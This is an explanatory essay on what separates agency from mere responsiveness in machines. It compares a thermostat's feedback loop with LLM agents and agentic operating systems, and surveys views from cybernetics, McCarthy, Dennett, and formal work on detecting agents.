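# Agency and mere responsiveness in AI systems, from thermostats to agentic operating systems

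## What a thermostat does and what an agentic operating system does

Agency is the capacity to act independently toward a goal. People have it, and most of us would say dogs have some. Philosophers, biologists, engineers and AI researchers disagree about whether a machine can have it and how much machinery that would take. Agency is usually contrasted with responsiveness, which means producing an output when an input arrives, by a rule fixed in advance. A doorbell is responsive because it rings when somebody presses the button.

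The question matters in practice because companies now sell AI agents. An AI agent is a model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act, receive the result and act again. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, including plans and computer code. Some of these agents run on what their makers call an agentic operating system. The thermostat is at the other end of the scale, and is often used as an example in the debate because it seems to hold to a target with a very simple mechanism.

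### The thermostat's loop

Take a wall thermostat in a room with one electric heater. The owner turns the dial to 20 °C. That number is the setpoint, the target value a controller tries to hold. Behind the dial sit a temperature sensor, a small circuit and a relay, which is a switch that opens and closes the heater's power line. The device also has a dead band, a range around the setpoint in which it leaves the heater alone. A dead band of one degree runs from 19.5 to 20.5 °C, and the whole rule fits in three lines:

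- below 19.5 °C, switch the heater on;
- above 20.5 °C, switch the heater off;
- anywhere between, leave the heater as it is.

On a cool evening the rule might play out like this:

| Time | Sensor reading | Heater before | Heater after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 20.0 °C | off | off |
| 18:25 | 19.4 °C | off | on |
| 18:45 | 20.0 °C | on | on |
| 19:00 | 20.6 °C | on | off |
| 19:30 | 20.0 °C | off | off |

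The reading is 20.0 °C three times, but the heater is running after only one of them. The relay's position therefore serves as a one-bit memory. Without the dead band, the relay would switch on and off whenever the reading fluctuated around 20.0 °C, and it would soon wear out.

The heater warms the air, the air warms the sensor, and the sensor's new reading sets the relay again. This is a feedback loop, in which a system measures the result of its own action and uses it to set the next one. A timer that runs the heater from six to eight every morning has no such loop, so it keeps heating a room that is already too hot, whereas a thermostat switches the heater off. The thermostat also compensates for events its designer never listed. If somebody opens a window, the reading drops and the heater runs for longer, although nothing in the device represents windows.

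Engineers would call the three-line rule the thermostat's policy, meaning the rule, written or learned, that maps what a system observes to what it does. A better thermostat can illustrate four more terms. Suppose it stored the fact that this room gains three degrees an hour with the heater on. It would then have a world model, which is information inside a system used to predict what will follow from each possible action. If the room is at 17 °C and the owner wants 20 °C by seven in the morning, the thermostat could calculate that it should leave the heater off until six and then run it for an hour. This is planning, or choosing a sequence of actions by predicting where it leads. If the house also had a heat pump, the thermostat could compare the cost and speed of heating the room with each device and pick one. This is choice, or selecting one of several available actions by comparing their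 expected results. If the owner bought a stronger heater, the thermostat could measure that the room now gains five degrees an hour and start heating later. This is adaptation, or changing one's policy when the effects of one's actions change.

The plain thermostat does none of this. With the stronger heater, its thresholds stay at 19.5 and 20.5, and the room overshoots a little more. Some thermostats learn a household's habits or start the heating early, but people argue about the plain one.

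### One request, step by step

A user might ask an agent on a desktop computer to "sort my tax documents and send them to my accountant." The user specifies the result but not the steps. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025), an announcement of new Windows features, presents this as the change that agents bring, with users stating an outcome instead of performing a series of keystrokes and mouse clicks. One of its examples is similar to the tax request and uses Claude, an agent from the AI company Anthropic. With the user's consent, Claude connects to the computer's files, finds meeting notes and status updates, and writes an executive summary that can be sent directly through the Outlook mail program.

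To handle the tax request, a program around the model, often called a harness, would typically send the model the user's words and descriptions of its tools for listing folders, reading files, copying files, searching the contacts and sending email. The model has to interpret the request, because "sort" could mean picking the tax papers out of everything else or filing them by kind, and the request doesn't give the accountant's name. The model then drafts steps. It might start with the Documents and Downloads folders, open anything with an unclear name, copy the right papers into a new folder, find the accountant's address and write the email. Finding the address is a subgoal, an aim a system adopts because it serves another aim.

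A language model only produces text, so to open a folder it writes a short structured line that gives a tool's name and inputs. The harness picks up that line, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. Suppose the first call returns 212 file names, nine of them like "scan_0043.pdf". The model reads those nine files and finds that six are receipts and interest statements and three have nothing to do with tax. (Any of them could also contain a prompt injection, text that an AI agent mistakes for an instruction.) The contact search then returns two accountants, so the model adds a step to its plan, searches recent mail and finds that the user switched accounting firms in the spring. The mail server rejects the first email because the attachments are too large, so the model compresses the folder and tries again, or stops and asks the user what to do. The loop ends when the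 model writes a reply without a tool call.

There is a feedback loop here too. The rejected email, like the reading of 19.4 °C, is a measured result that determines the next action. But the thermostat's designer specified the action for every possible sensor reading in three lines, whereas nobody wrote a line for the case of two accountants, one of them out of date. From the outside, drafting steps and switching to another route look like planning and choice. It is harder to tell whether the steps are based on predictions of their consequences or the model is reproducing the kind of list that people write in such situations, and some of the disagreement about AI agents is over this question.

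### Two meanings of "agentic operating system"

An ordinary operating system, such as Windows or Linux, starts and stops programs, shares out memory and processor time, and controls who may open which file. The phrase "agentic operating system" can mean a system that is also built to host AI agents that act for the user, or one that itself turns stated intentions into actions. People use related terms even more loosely. Sharma and Shah (2026) complain in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* that "AI operating system" has come to cover model platforms, orchestration products and infrastructure schedulers. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was not describing an operating system in any technical sense when he called the company's Copilot assistant the new "OS for work" (Kelly, 2026, *Microsoft wants to make Copilot the 'new OS for work'*).

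Windows is the main example of a host. Microsoft's support page *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes an agent workspace and an agent account. The workspace is a separate Windows session with its own desktop, where an agent can click and type while the user keeps working in another session. The account is a user account for the agent. Programs on a PC normally run under the account of whoever started them, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether a person or a program moved a file. With a separate account, Windows can record the agent's actions separately from the user's and give the agent narrower permissions than the user has.

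In the tax example, the agent would work from its own account and ask for access to the user's files. Windows can give it access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the preview versions that Microsoft describes, the user can set each agent to always have access, ask every time, or never have access. The agent reaches other programs through agent connectors, which follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools. Not every agent on Windows gets a separate session. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, an undated product page, describes a coding agent that runs in the user's own session, with tags on the processes it starts so that administrators can trace them.

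All of this is infrastructure. According to Microsoft's support page, the setting that creates the accounts and workspaces "has no AI capabilities on its own". The agents that the user installs provide those capabilities.

The other meaning comes mostly from research. An early design is AIOS, short for "LLM-based agent operating system", from 2024. *AgentOS* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) builds on it and proposes replacing the desktop with a single text or voice prompt, backed by an "agent kernel". A kernel is the core of an operating system. One part of the agent kernel turns the user's loosely worded request into a structured intention. The other part splits that intention into subtasks, assigns them to several agents and passes the resulting commands to a conventional operating system, which still runs in the background. The agent kernel also has to ration the language model, dividing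 the amount of text it can take in and the number of calls it will accept among the agents, much as an ordinary kernel divides processor time among programs.

Wang, Du and colleagues built IntentOS at a lower level, as a modified version of Linux. *An Agentic OS Kernel for Flexible and Enhanced Semantics* (2026) explains it with a well-known inefficiency. Programs request services from the kernel through a fixed set of system calls. To start a new program on Linux, a running program typically makes two calls in a row, `fork` and then `execve`. The first duplicates the running program's memory records, and the second throws the copy away. The researchers measured this copying at about 79% of the time `fork` takes. Neither call carries information about the purpose of the request, so the kernel can't skip the useless copying.

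IntentOS adds a new kind of call in which a program describes what it wants in a plain English sentence. A language model then composes a plan from small kernel functions. For "create a process and run a new program at once", the models' plan skipped the copying done by the usual pair of calls and took up to about 70% less time. In a real command shell, the best saving was 17.55%. Across 31 such requests and four models, Wang and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 98.38% for plans, compared with 66.74% when the same models received the kernel's source code and had to write new system calls.

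### Where the planning happens

The two meanings differ less than they seem to when we look at which part does the planning. In IntentOS, a language model plans, but it runs in a separate component outside the kernel and cannot execute anything. The kernel executes the plans, usually without involving the model, because the model needs tens of seconds or more to produce a plan, while a system call takes microseconds to milliseconds. Wang and colleagues therefore have the kernel store each plan the model makes. The next time a program sends the same request with different file names, the kernel runs the stored plan without calling the model.

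At that point an agentic operating system works much as a thermostat does, with a rule fixed in advance turning an input into an output. A stored plan may contain branches and loops, and a checking program makes sure beforehand that every loop ends, but the plan is not revised while it runs. If a step fails, the kernel undoes that step's effects and returns an error to the program that made the request, whereas the tax agent looked for another way when the mail server refused its message. In IntentOS, too, a model revises plans, but it does so in a slower background process, using measurements from the running kernel to rewrite the plans that programs use most.

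The same thing happens in AgentOS when a user sets up a standing instruction. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the system to watch for invoices from the finance director, check the amount against a budget spreadsheet and draft a payment authorisation if the figures match. The agent kernel turns this into a stored module. The module as a whole repeats the same steps each time it is triggered, although reading a messy invoice may still take a language model. Interpreting the user's original instruction took more than this kind of triggered repetition.

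The division is even clearer in Windows. It checks a table to decide whether an account may open a folder or a program may contact a web address. *Microsoft Execution Containers* explains that Microsoft intends such limits to hold whatever the model decides. Agents need this sort of host because their own behaviour does not come from a table. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) contrasts them with traditional applications because an agent's behaviour is "often generated at runtime", frequently as new code for each request. Sharma and Shah draw the same line between a process executing a program's instructions and a goal-directed agent. Their AOS is a layer for approving, coordinating and recording what agents do, and it leaves the control of processes, files and memory to Linux or Windows.

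Perhaps the clearest example is OS3, which Rabbit, a California company that makes a handheld AI device, released in September 2026 and sells as an agentic operating system. According to *Rabbit's new OS lives in the cloud and borrows your laptop* (Pogorelec, 2026), the user states a goal in a chat, and OS3 picks one of up to five connected devices, then operates the software on it or writes code to achieve the goal. But Rabbit does not supply the model. Users bring their own from one of the AI labs or run one locally, and they can swap it without losing the system's memory or skills. If the part that plans can be replaced without changing the rest of the system, then the planning does not belong to the operating system in any deep sense.

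In June 2026 Microsoft announced Aion 1.0 Plan, a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), made for reasoning and calling tools. Visual Studio Magazine's *At Build 2026, Microsoft Sets Up Windows as an OS* (2026) reported that it would come as part of Windows on sufficiently powerful PCs. A copy of Windows that includes a planner is more than a host, but the account system and permission checks would work as before, and the planning would still come from a model and the loop around it.

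Sending the tax documents required both the loop and the model. The loop is a few lines of ordinary code that send text to the model, run whatever tool the reply specifies, and repeat. The model, called once, turns one text into another and stops. Since the model's parameters normally stay the same between calls, a sceptic can say that each call is itself a response by a fixed rule, though an enormously complicated one.

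### What the makers offer in late 2026

Much of this is newer and less finished than the name suggests. When Microsoft last updated its support page on agent workspaces, in December 2025, the feature was a preview for volunteer testers. It was off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on, which enabled it for everyone who used the machine. Since then the company has moved fastest on containment. Its execution containers, which limit what an agent can reach, went from an early preview in June 2026 to general availability in October, as *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) confirmed. Copilot's own ability to act on the PC was still to come. In a post from the same month, reprinted on a Windows forum as *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, the company wrote that Copilot "will be able to" take action on the user's behalf, with permission.

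Businesses can already rent cloud PCs for their agents. Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026), a product update from November, covers Windows 365 for Agents, a service that has been generally available since earlier in the year. An agent can use its PC to operate old business software that otherwise needs a person to click through it. Cloud PCs that persist between tasks, for agents that run long business processes, are still in private preview.

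Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its system for keeping track of them, since the product launched in May. The figure covers agents from Microsoft and other companies, so it does not measure how many run on Windows, and registration is little evidence of how much an agent does unprompted. Pogorelec noted that Rabbit told customers OS3 acts on instructions and does not start tasks on its own. Among the research designs, IntentOS is a working prototype, while AgentOS and AOS are proposals.

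### Four views of the difference

Everyone agrees that the tax agent does more than the thermostat, but there are four main views on which of the differences, if any, makes something an agent. On the feedback view, correcting toward a target is already a small amount of agency, so the thermostat has a little and the tax agent has more. The adaptation view is stricter and defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. On the own-aims view, neither test is enough, because an agent must act on reasons or needs of its own, whereas the thermostat's owner chose 20 °C and the user gave the tax agent its errand. The profile view replaces the single test with several separate abilities, each present to a degree.

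## The view that a thermostat is already a simple agent

On the feedback view, a dog or a tax agent differs from a thermostat in how much it can do, not in kind. People have argued for this view in two ways. In the 1940s, the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, looked for the mechanism that gives a machine a purpose. Later, philosophers and computer scientists asked when it makes sense for an observer to describe a machine in terms of beliefs and goals. Few of them would call a thermostat an agent without qualification.

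### Purpose as the correction of error

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed but led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between how things are and some target. He and Bigelow developed the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. Their short paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), sorts all behaviour through a series of yes-or-no divisions, based only on what goes into an object and what comes out.

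"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first classifies behaviour by its source of energy. A thrown stone is passive because all its energy comes from the throw, whereas an active object supplies the energy for its own output. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. A roulette wheel has no goal. Neither does a clock, even though somebody built it for a purpose, because its hands don't move toward any final position. Purposeful behaviour is then divided by whether it uses feedback. A frog's strike at a fly does not, because it ends before any nerve signal could correct it, but a target-seeking torpedo is guided by signals from its target all the way. Behaviour with feedback is divided again by whether it involves prediction. An amoeba just follows whatever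 it is reacting to, while a cat runs toward the place where the mouse will be.

Like the torpedo, the thermostat is active, purposeful and guided by feedback. Both rank one step below the cat because they cannot predict. The feedback has to be negative, meaning that the remaining error controls the behaviour and the behaviour reduces the error. If the setpoint is 20 °C and the room is at 19.4 °C, the error is 0.6 degrees, and the heater reduces it by warming the room.

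Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to rescue the word "teleology", the explanation of things by their goals. Scientists distrusted it because it seemed to make a future event the cause of a present one. But the error in a feedback loop exists now, so no future event has to act as a cause. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, describes such a loop as a circle of present causes with present effects.

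The cyberneticists also argued from human movement. A person who lifts a glass of water chooses the purpose, bringing the glass to the mouth, but not which muscles to contract. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement, can decide to lift the glass as well as anyone, but their hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, until the water spills. A badly damped machine misses a moving target in the same way, overshooting on one side and then further on the other. This similarity is good evidence that people use feedback when they act on purpose, but much weaker evidence that having a purpose involves nothing more than feedback.

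The philosopher Richard Taylor made roughly this complaint in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), where he observed that the definitions were far too broad. Under them, an object that stands still while other things move around it would count as "behaving". He also imagined a ship pulling a torpedo toward itself by a rope tied to the torpedo's nose. The rope straightens the torpedo's course whenever it drifts, and the torpedo reaches its target, yet nobody would credit it with a purpose. The 1943 scheme can handle this case by classing the torpedo as passive, since the ship supplies the energy.

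In his harder objection, Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless object without tacitly relying on the purposes of the people who made it or use it. A thermostat regularly brings a room to 20 °C, but it just as regularly adds to the electricity bill and wears down its relay. According to this objection, we call the temperature the goal because the owner wanted it. Taylor based his own account of purpose on belief and desire, including beliefs that a person holds without ever having thought about them.

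In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor emphatically objected to almost everything in their paper. In reply, they described a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down, and asked what difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a driver or a mechanism steers it. But Taylor could agree about every movement of the car and still hold that only a driver wants to hit the man.

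A defender of the feedback view can better identify the thermostat's goal by disturbing the system and watching what stays the same. When somebody opens a window, the heater runs longer, the bill goes up, and the temperature returns to 20 °C. The goal is the result that the device holds steady by letting others vary. This method identifies the goal without asking the owner, but it doesn't explain why holding something steady should amount to wanting it.

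### The ball in the bowl

If restoring a target state after a disturbance is enough to make a thermostat an agent, then a ball in a bowl implausibly counts as one too. When nudged away from the bottom, the ball rolls back, overshoots, and eventually settles there again.

Alex Flint's essay *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere within a much larger set, even if something disturbs it along the way. A ball in a bowl fits this definition, and so does a thermostat together with its heater and room. But optimization is a broader idea than agency. Flint also asks whether the system can be divided into a part that optimizes and a part it works on, and whether a very small change could leave the system optimizing toward a different target. These questions help to distinguish the thermostat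 from the ball.

The thermostat does well on both criteria. The wall unit is separate from the room it controls, and a slight turn of its dial brings the whole room to 18 °C instead of 20. A ball in a bowl has no separate part steering it, and someone has to tilt or reshape the bowl to change where the ball comes to rest. Even a small tilt moves the resting place a little, so the difference between the two systems is one of degree.

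Rosenblueth and colleagues would exclude the ball more directly, because its energy came from whoever lifted it onto the side. But their energy test is hard to apply to the thermostat, because they also class as passive anything that only controls energy that remains outside it, like a bird soaring on the wind. A wall unit by itself seems to do just that, since the heat comes from the heater. The thermostat is clearly active only if we count the heater as part of it, and the behaviour alone doesn't settle whether we should.

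### Three beliefs and a goal

Taylor thought that purpose required belief. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who invented the term "artificial intelligence", was prepared to say that a thermostat has beliefs. McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) distinguishes between when it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine and when it is useful. The ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. It is useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it.

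McCarthy claimed that ascribing beliefs to thermostats was legitimate but of very little use. Engineers understand them well without it, and he admitted that he chose the example partly as a provocation. But the device is so simple that one can list every belief and goal he ascribed to it. It has three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, each corresponding to a state of the device. Its one goal is that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about the weather, the battle of Waterloo or even whether the heat is on, and none about its own beliefs.

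Ascribing beliefs to thermostats begins to be useful when something breaks. McCarthy's house had thermostats upstairs and downstairs that controlled the flow of hot water, and another that controlled the furnace. One day it was too hot upstairs. One possible explanation was that the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, and another was that the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to shut off the water, but the valve had stuck. McCarthy remarked that the system didn't know it had failed, whereas a more advanced one would know whether its actions succeeded, report its failures and adapt to them. The tax agent does something like this when the mail server rejects its message.

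He treated operating systems the same way. In 1979 many users often shared one large computer, and the operating system divided the computer's time among them. If it did not run somebody's program, perhaps it "believed" that the user had just had a turn or had used up a quota. A person could test such guesses with little knowledge of the code.

On this view, complexity has little to do with agency. McCarthy noted that a car is more complex than a thermostat, yet it is hard to find beliefs or goals to ascribe to it. He also proposed that an output is a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. Had the dial been set to 17 °C, the heater would have stayed off at 19.4 °C, so the thermostat's heating seems to meet this condition, at least within the simple theory that ascribes intentions to it.

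The philosopher John Searle found this view absurd. In a passage from *Minds, Brains, and Science* that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints, he calls McCarthy's claim his "all-time favourite" exaggerated claim about computers and says he admires McCarthy's courage. Searle's serious argument is the Chinese room. Somebody who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written Chinese questions by following a rule book. The answers are convincing, but the person understands none of them, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. A thermostat, which follows a three-line rule, has an even weaker claim to understanding.

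McCarthy's paper already contained a reply of sorts. He saw no need to say that the thermostat understands the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat's. He also declined to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X", since he was ascribing mental qualities one at a time rather than a whole mind. Searle's argument does not undermine such a minimal notion of belief. But if having a belief only means being in a state that an observer can usefully label, then the thermostat's three beliefs tell us little about whether it acts independently.

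### Dennett's borderline case

The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the idea of an intentional system in *Intentional Systems* (1971). In *True Believers* (1981), he claims that if treating something as an intentional system predicts its behaviour well, it is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we work out its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its designer meant it to do, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act to further its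 goals in the light of those beliefs. As a rule of thumb, we assume it believes all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available.

The procedure is quick to apply to a thermostat, because temperature is all that it senses and all that matters to it. Dennett predicts that the thermostat will turn off the boiler as soon as it comes to believe that the room is warm enough, and it does. The same reasoning predicts that a chess computer will leave a knight alone if taking it would lose a rook. This reasoning even helps with lightning. An electrician explained to Dennett how to protect a water pump by saying that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path.

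Lightning passes this test, which raises the worry that anything would. But Dennett requires more than a single lucky prediction. He counts only systems whose behaviour the strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously". People easily meet that standard, because the strategy yields countless predictions about them that nobody could get from physics in practice. It yields only about two predictions about a thermostat, and these are already in the manual.

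*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* presses this point with a "unity condition". An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those occasions. Their common feature is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, so its supposed desire for warmth doesn't unify any cases that the mechanism doesn't already unify. McCarthy's partial answer was to consider the whole class of possible thermostats, which measure and represent temperature by very different means but vary less in their belief structure. For one particular thermostat, though, the objection looks largely right.

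Dennett later described the thermostat as the simplest artifact that can sustain the intentional stance. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) explain why it is a borderline case. One can describe it as a reactive device ("if the temperature is below the command, start heating") or as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the command"), and the two descriptions are about equally simple.

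### Computing the odds

Orseau and his co-authors turned this comparison into a calculation. Their observer sees a system's inputs and outputs and chooses between two kinds of explanation. A device explanation maps inputs directly to outputs, while an agent explanation derives the outputs from an assumed goal.

The observer first lists the possible devices. Each is a rule that uses the history so far to give a probability for every possible next output. Simpler rules get more weight. In the theoretical version, a rule that takes *L* bits to write down gets a weight of 2^(−*L*). The observer multiplies each rule's weight by the probability the rule gives to the outputs actually seen, then adds up the results to get a total, *D*.

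The observer then lists the possible goals, each written as a function that scores what happens. For every goal, the observer works out the best action at each step, given what is known about the environment, and assumes that an agent takes a best action most of the time and makes some mistakes. This gives a probability for the outputs under each goal. Weighting and adding these gives a second total, *G*. If the observer starts out thinking that agent and device are equally likely, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

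P(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*D* + *G*)

For a thermostat with thresholds at 19.5 and 20.5 °C, the device description must include those two numbers and which way to switch at each. The agent description must include a target of 20 °C and a tolerance of half a degree. It can omit the switching instruction, which follows from the goal and the fact that the heater warms the room, but it must add a preference against needless switching to predict that the heater stays as it is between the thresholds. Both the saving and the addition are small. If the two descriptions were the same length and predicted the relay equally well, *D* and *G* would be equal and the probability of an agent would be one half. A system only slightly more complicated than a thermostat can fall clearly on one side, because the probability would rise to two thirds if the agent description were one bit shorter and to 99.9%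 if it were ten bits shorter.

Orseau and colleagues argued the thermostat case in words and did their calculations on a toy world, a grid with walls and four coloured balloons where the experimenter moves a triangle around. In the device explanation, the triangle's next move depends only on its last move and what is directly in front of it, which still allows about 10^14 different fixed rules. In the agent explanation, the triangle is trying to reach one of the balloons. The scores below measure how badly each explanation fits, so lower is better, and each point of difference multiplies the odds in favour of the lower-scoring explanation by about 2.7.

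| What the triangle does | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

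The direct route to the magenta balloon favours the agent explanation by more than 900 to 1, and the clumsy route to the blue one still counts as goal-directed. The wall-follower result is less convincing. One might well say that it wants to avoid walls, but the researchers had allowed only four goals, all of them balloons, so the agent explanation could not include that one. In another run, the triangle set off toward one balloon, then changed course and went to a different one. An agent explanation with a single fixed goal scored 92.14, worse than the device explanation at 64.49. When the researchers allowed the agent's goal to change, its score improved to 30.30, making the agent explanation the better one for the same movements.

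The same reasoning applies to the ball in the bowl. In Orseau and colleagues' example of a falling stone, saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give the path directly. Similarly, saying that the ball wants to be at the bottom of the bowl doesn't explain why it rolls past the bottom and up the other side.

The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is at the other extreme from the thermostat. It turns a board position directly into a move, and it plays at a high level even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. So a purely reactive system can count strongly as an agent. A sceptic may be right that each call to a language model is only a response by a fixed rule, but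 on this account that wouldn't settle whether the system is an agent. The test would be whether "get the tax papers to the accountant" predicts the tax agent's actions, including when it gives up halfway, better than any manageable rule does.

The formula is more exact than its inputs. If the list of devices includes every possible program, it includes planners, so a device explanation can imitate any agent by adding a planner of fixed length. That limits how strongly the evidence can ever favour an agent. The researchers suggest penalising slow programs as well as long ones, but the agent explanation's planning would then go unpenalised, and everything might start to look like an agent. To correct for this, they propose doubling the penalty for the length of goals. They acknowledge that the resulting probability is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.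 Because the thermostat falls near the middle between device and agent, such choices can determine how it is classified.

### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this dependence is not a defect of one formula. They use a definition from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and his co-authors, which requires a boundary, actions that originate in the system, a goal, and behaviour that adjusts in pursuit of that goal. They say that someone has to decide how to apply each requirement, because the system itself doesn't determine the choice. Together, the four choices form a reference frame, and a thermostat may have agency in one frame but not in another.

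Before deciding whether a thermostat is an agent, we have to decide where its boundary lies. We could draw it around the wall unit, whose only output is the position of a relay, or around the unit and the heater, whose output is heat. If we also include the owner, the system chooses its own setpoint, and the objection that its goal came from outside no longer applies. Abel and colleagues borrow a similar example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick counts as part of the person holding it for some purposes and as part of the surroundings for others.

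Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include in the model. A wall knocked down by a wrecking ball doesn't originate its fall, while a bird does originate the flapping of its wings. A thermostat is in between. If the model's only variables are the temperature reading and the relay, the cold air outside the device explains its behavior. If we add the setpoint, part of the explanation for the heater's behavior lies inside the device.

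The choice of goal is the most troublesome. Abel and colleagues point out that even a broken thermostat, stuck on an output of 20 °C, fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 °C", and that we could credit a rock with the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Mathematically, any behaviour is consistent with a reward function that gives zero for everything. The goal of a working thermostat is also open to disagreement. Suppose somebody holds a candle under the sensor while the room is at 15 °C, and the heater stays off. This is a mistake if the goal is a warm room, but correct if the goal is a sensor reading of 20 °C. Yin, in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, would favour the second goal, since he holds that living things, too, are collections of feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs.

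Even if agency depends on the reference frame, it isn't whatever we like to say it is. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it against the train or the track, but once we have picked one, the answer is a fact. Some frames are also better than others. Describing a thermostat as having the goal "hold the room at 20 °C" helps us predict what will happen when somebody opens a window, while describing a rock as having the goal "be a rock" tells us nothing new. Abel and colleagues mention predictive usefulness, Dennett's criterion, as one possible way to choose a frame, but they leave open which principles are defensible. They also offer a philosophical argument rather than a proof, and have yet to define a reference frame mathematically. Their argument is strongest as a warning that the question "is a thermostat an agent?" is incomplete without a reference frame.

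The last of the four choices is what counts as adaptation, and people differ on it. If any change of output in response to an input counts, the thermostat adapts every time it switches the heater. If adapting requires a change in the rule itself, the thermostat never adapts. It would keep sending the "heat" signal even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room.

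## The view that an agent would act differently if its actions had different effects

On the adaptation view, a thermostat isn't an agent if it keeps calling for heat after someone rewires its heater to cool the room, however well it held the room at 20 °C before.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the most precise version of the view. It requires that a system's policy, not just its output, would change if its actions had different effects. This builds on Dennett's idea that an agent acts because it expects a result it wants. If so, changing the result should change the action. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

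The rock also illustrates a complaint about Orseau and colleagues' calculation, which considers only what a system actually does. By that standard, a rock that fits by accident looks as purposeful as a plug that somebody cut to size.

### A mouse on ice

The definition uses causal graphs, in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect. We draw an arrow from one variable to another if the second responds when we change the first and hold all other variables fixed.

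Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. It heads left or right, but the floor is icy, so it lands where it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite square. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The graph has arrows from the mouse's decision to its position and from its position to whether it gets the cheese.

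If the mouse heads right, it has a 70% chance of getting the cheese. It can land on the right and find the cheese there (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or slip to the left and find the cheese there (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). If it heads left, its chance is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9, or 30%.

The graph so far doesn't distinguish a mouse from a marble, since a marble's direction would also affect where it ends up. To tell them apart, Kenton and colleagues add a second layer to the graph, with one "mechanism" node for each variable. A mechanism node stands for the way its variable depends on its causes. Here the three mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the placement of the cheese. An experimenter can change the slipperiness and the placement and see whether the decision rule responds.

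| Chance of landing where it intends | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it heads right | Success if it heads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that knows the cheese has moved from right to left will head left. If the cheese is still on the right but the ice is so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, it will also head left, because that is then the best way to end up on the right. These responses add arrows to the graph from the cheese's placement and the ice's slipperiness to the mouse's decision rule. Ordinary arrows run from a decision to its consequences, but these arrows, which a marble lacks, run from the way the consequences work back to the decision rule.

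Two further checks separate goals from means, and decisions from mere responses. In the first, the experimenter delivers the cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to care about the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese. In the second, the experimenter carries the mouse to a random square whatever it does, and its rule should again stop responding to the cheese placement. If the machine that drops the cheese also makes a draught that blows a leaf to the same side, the leaf's movement changes with the cheese placement too. But it would do so even if the leaf's position affected nothing, so the leaf isn't deciding anything.

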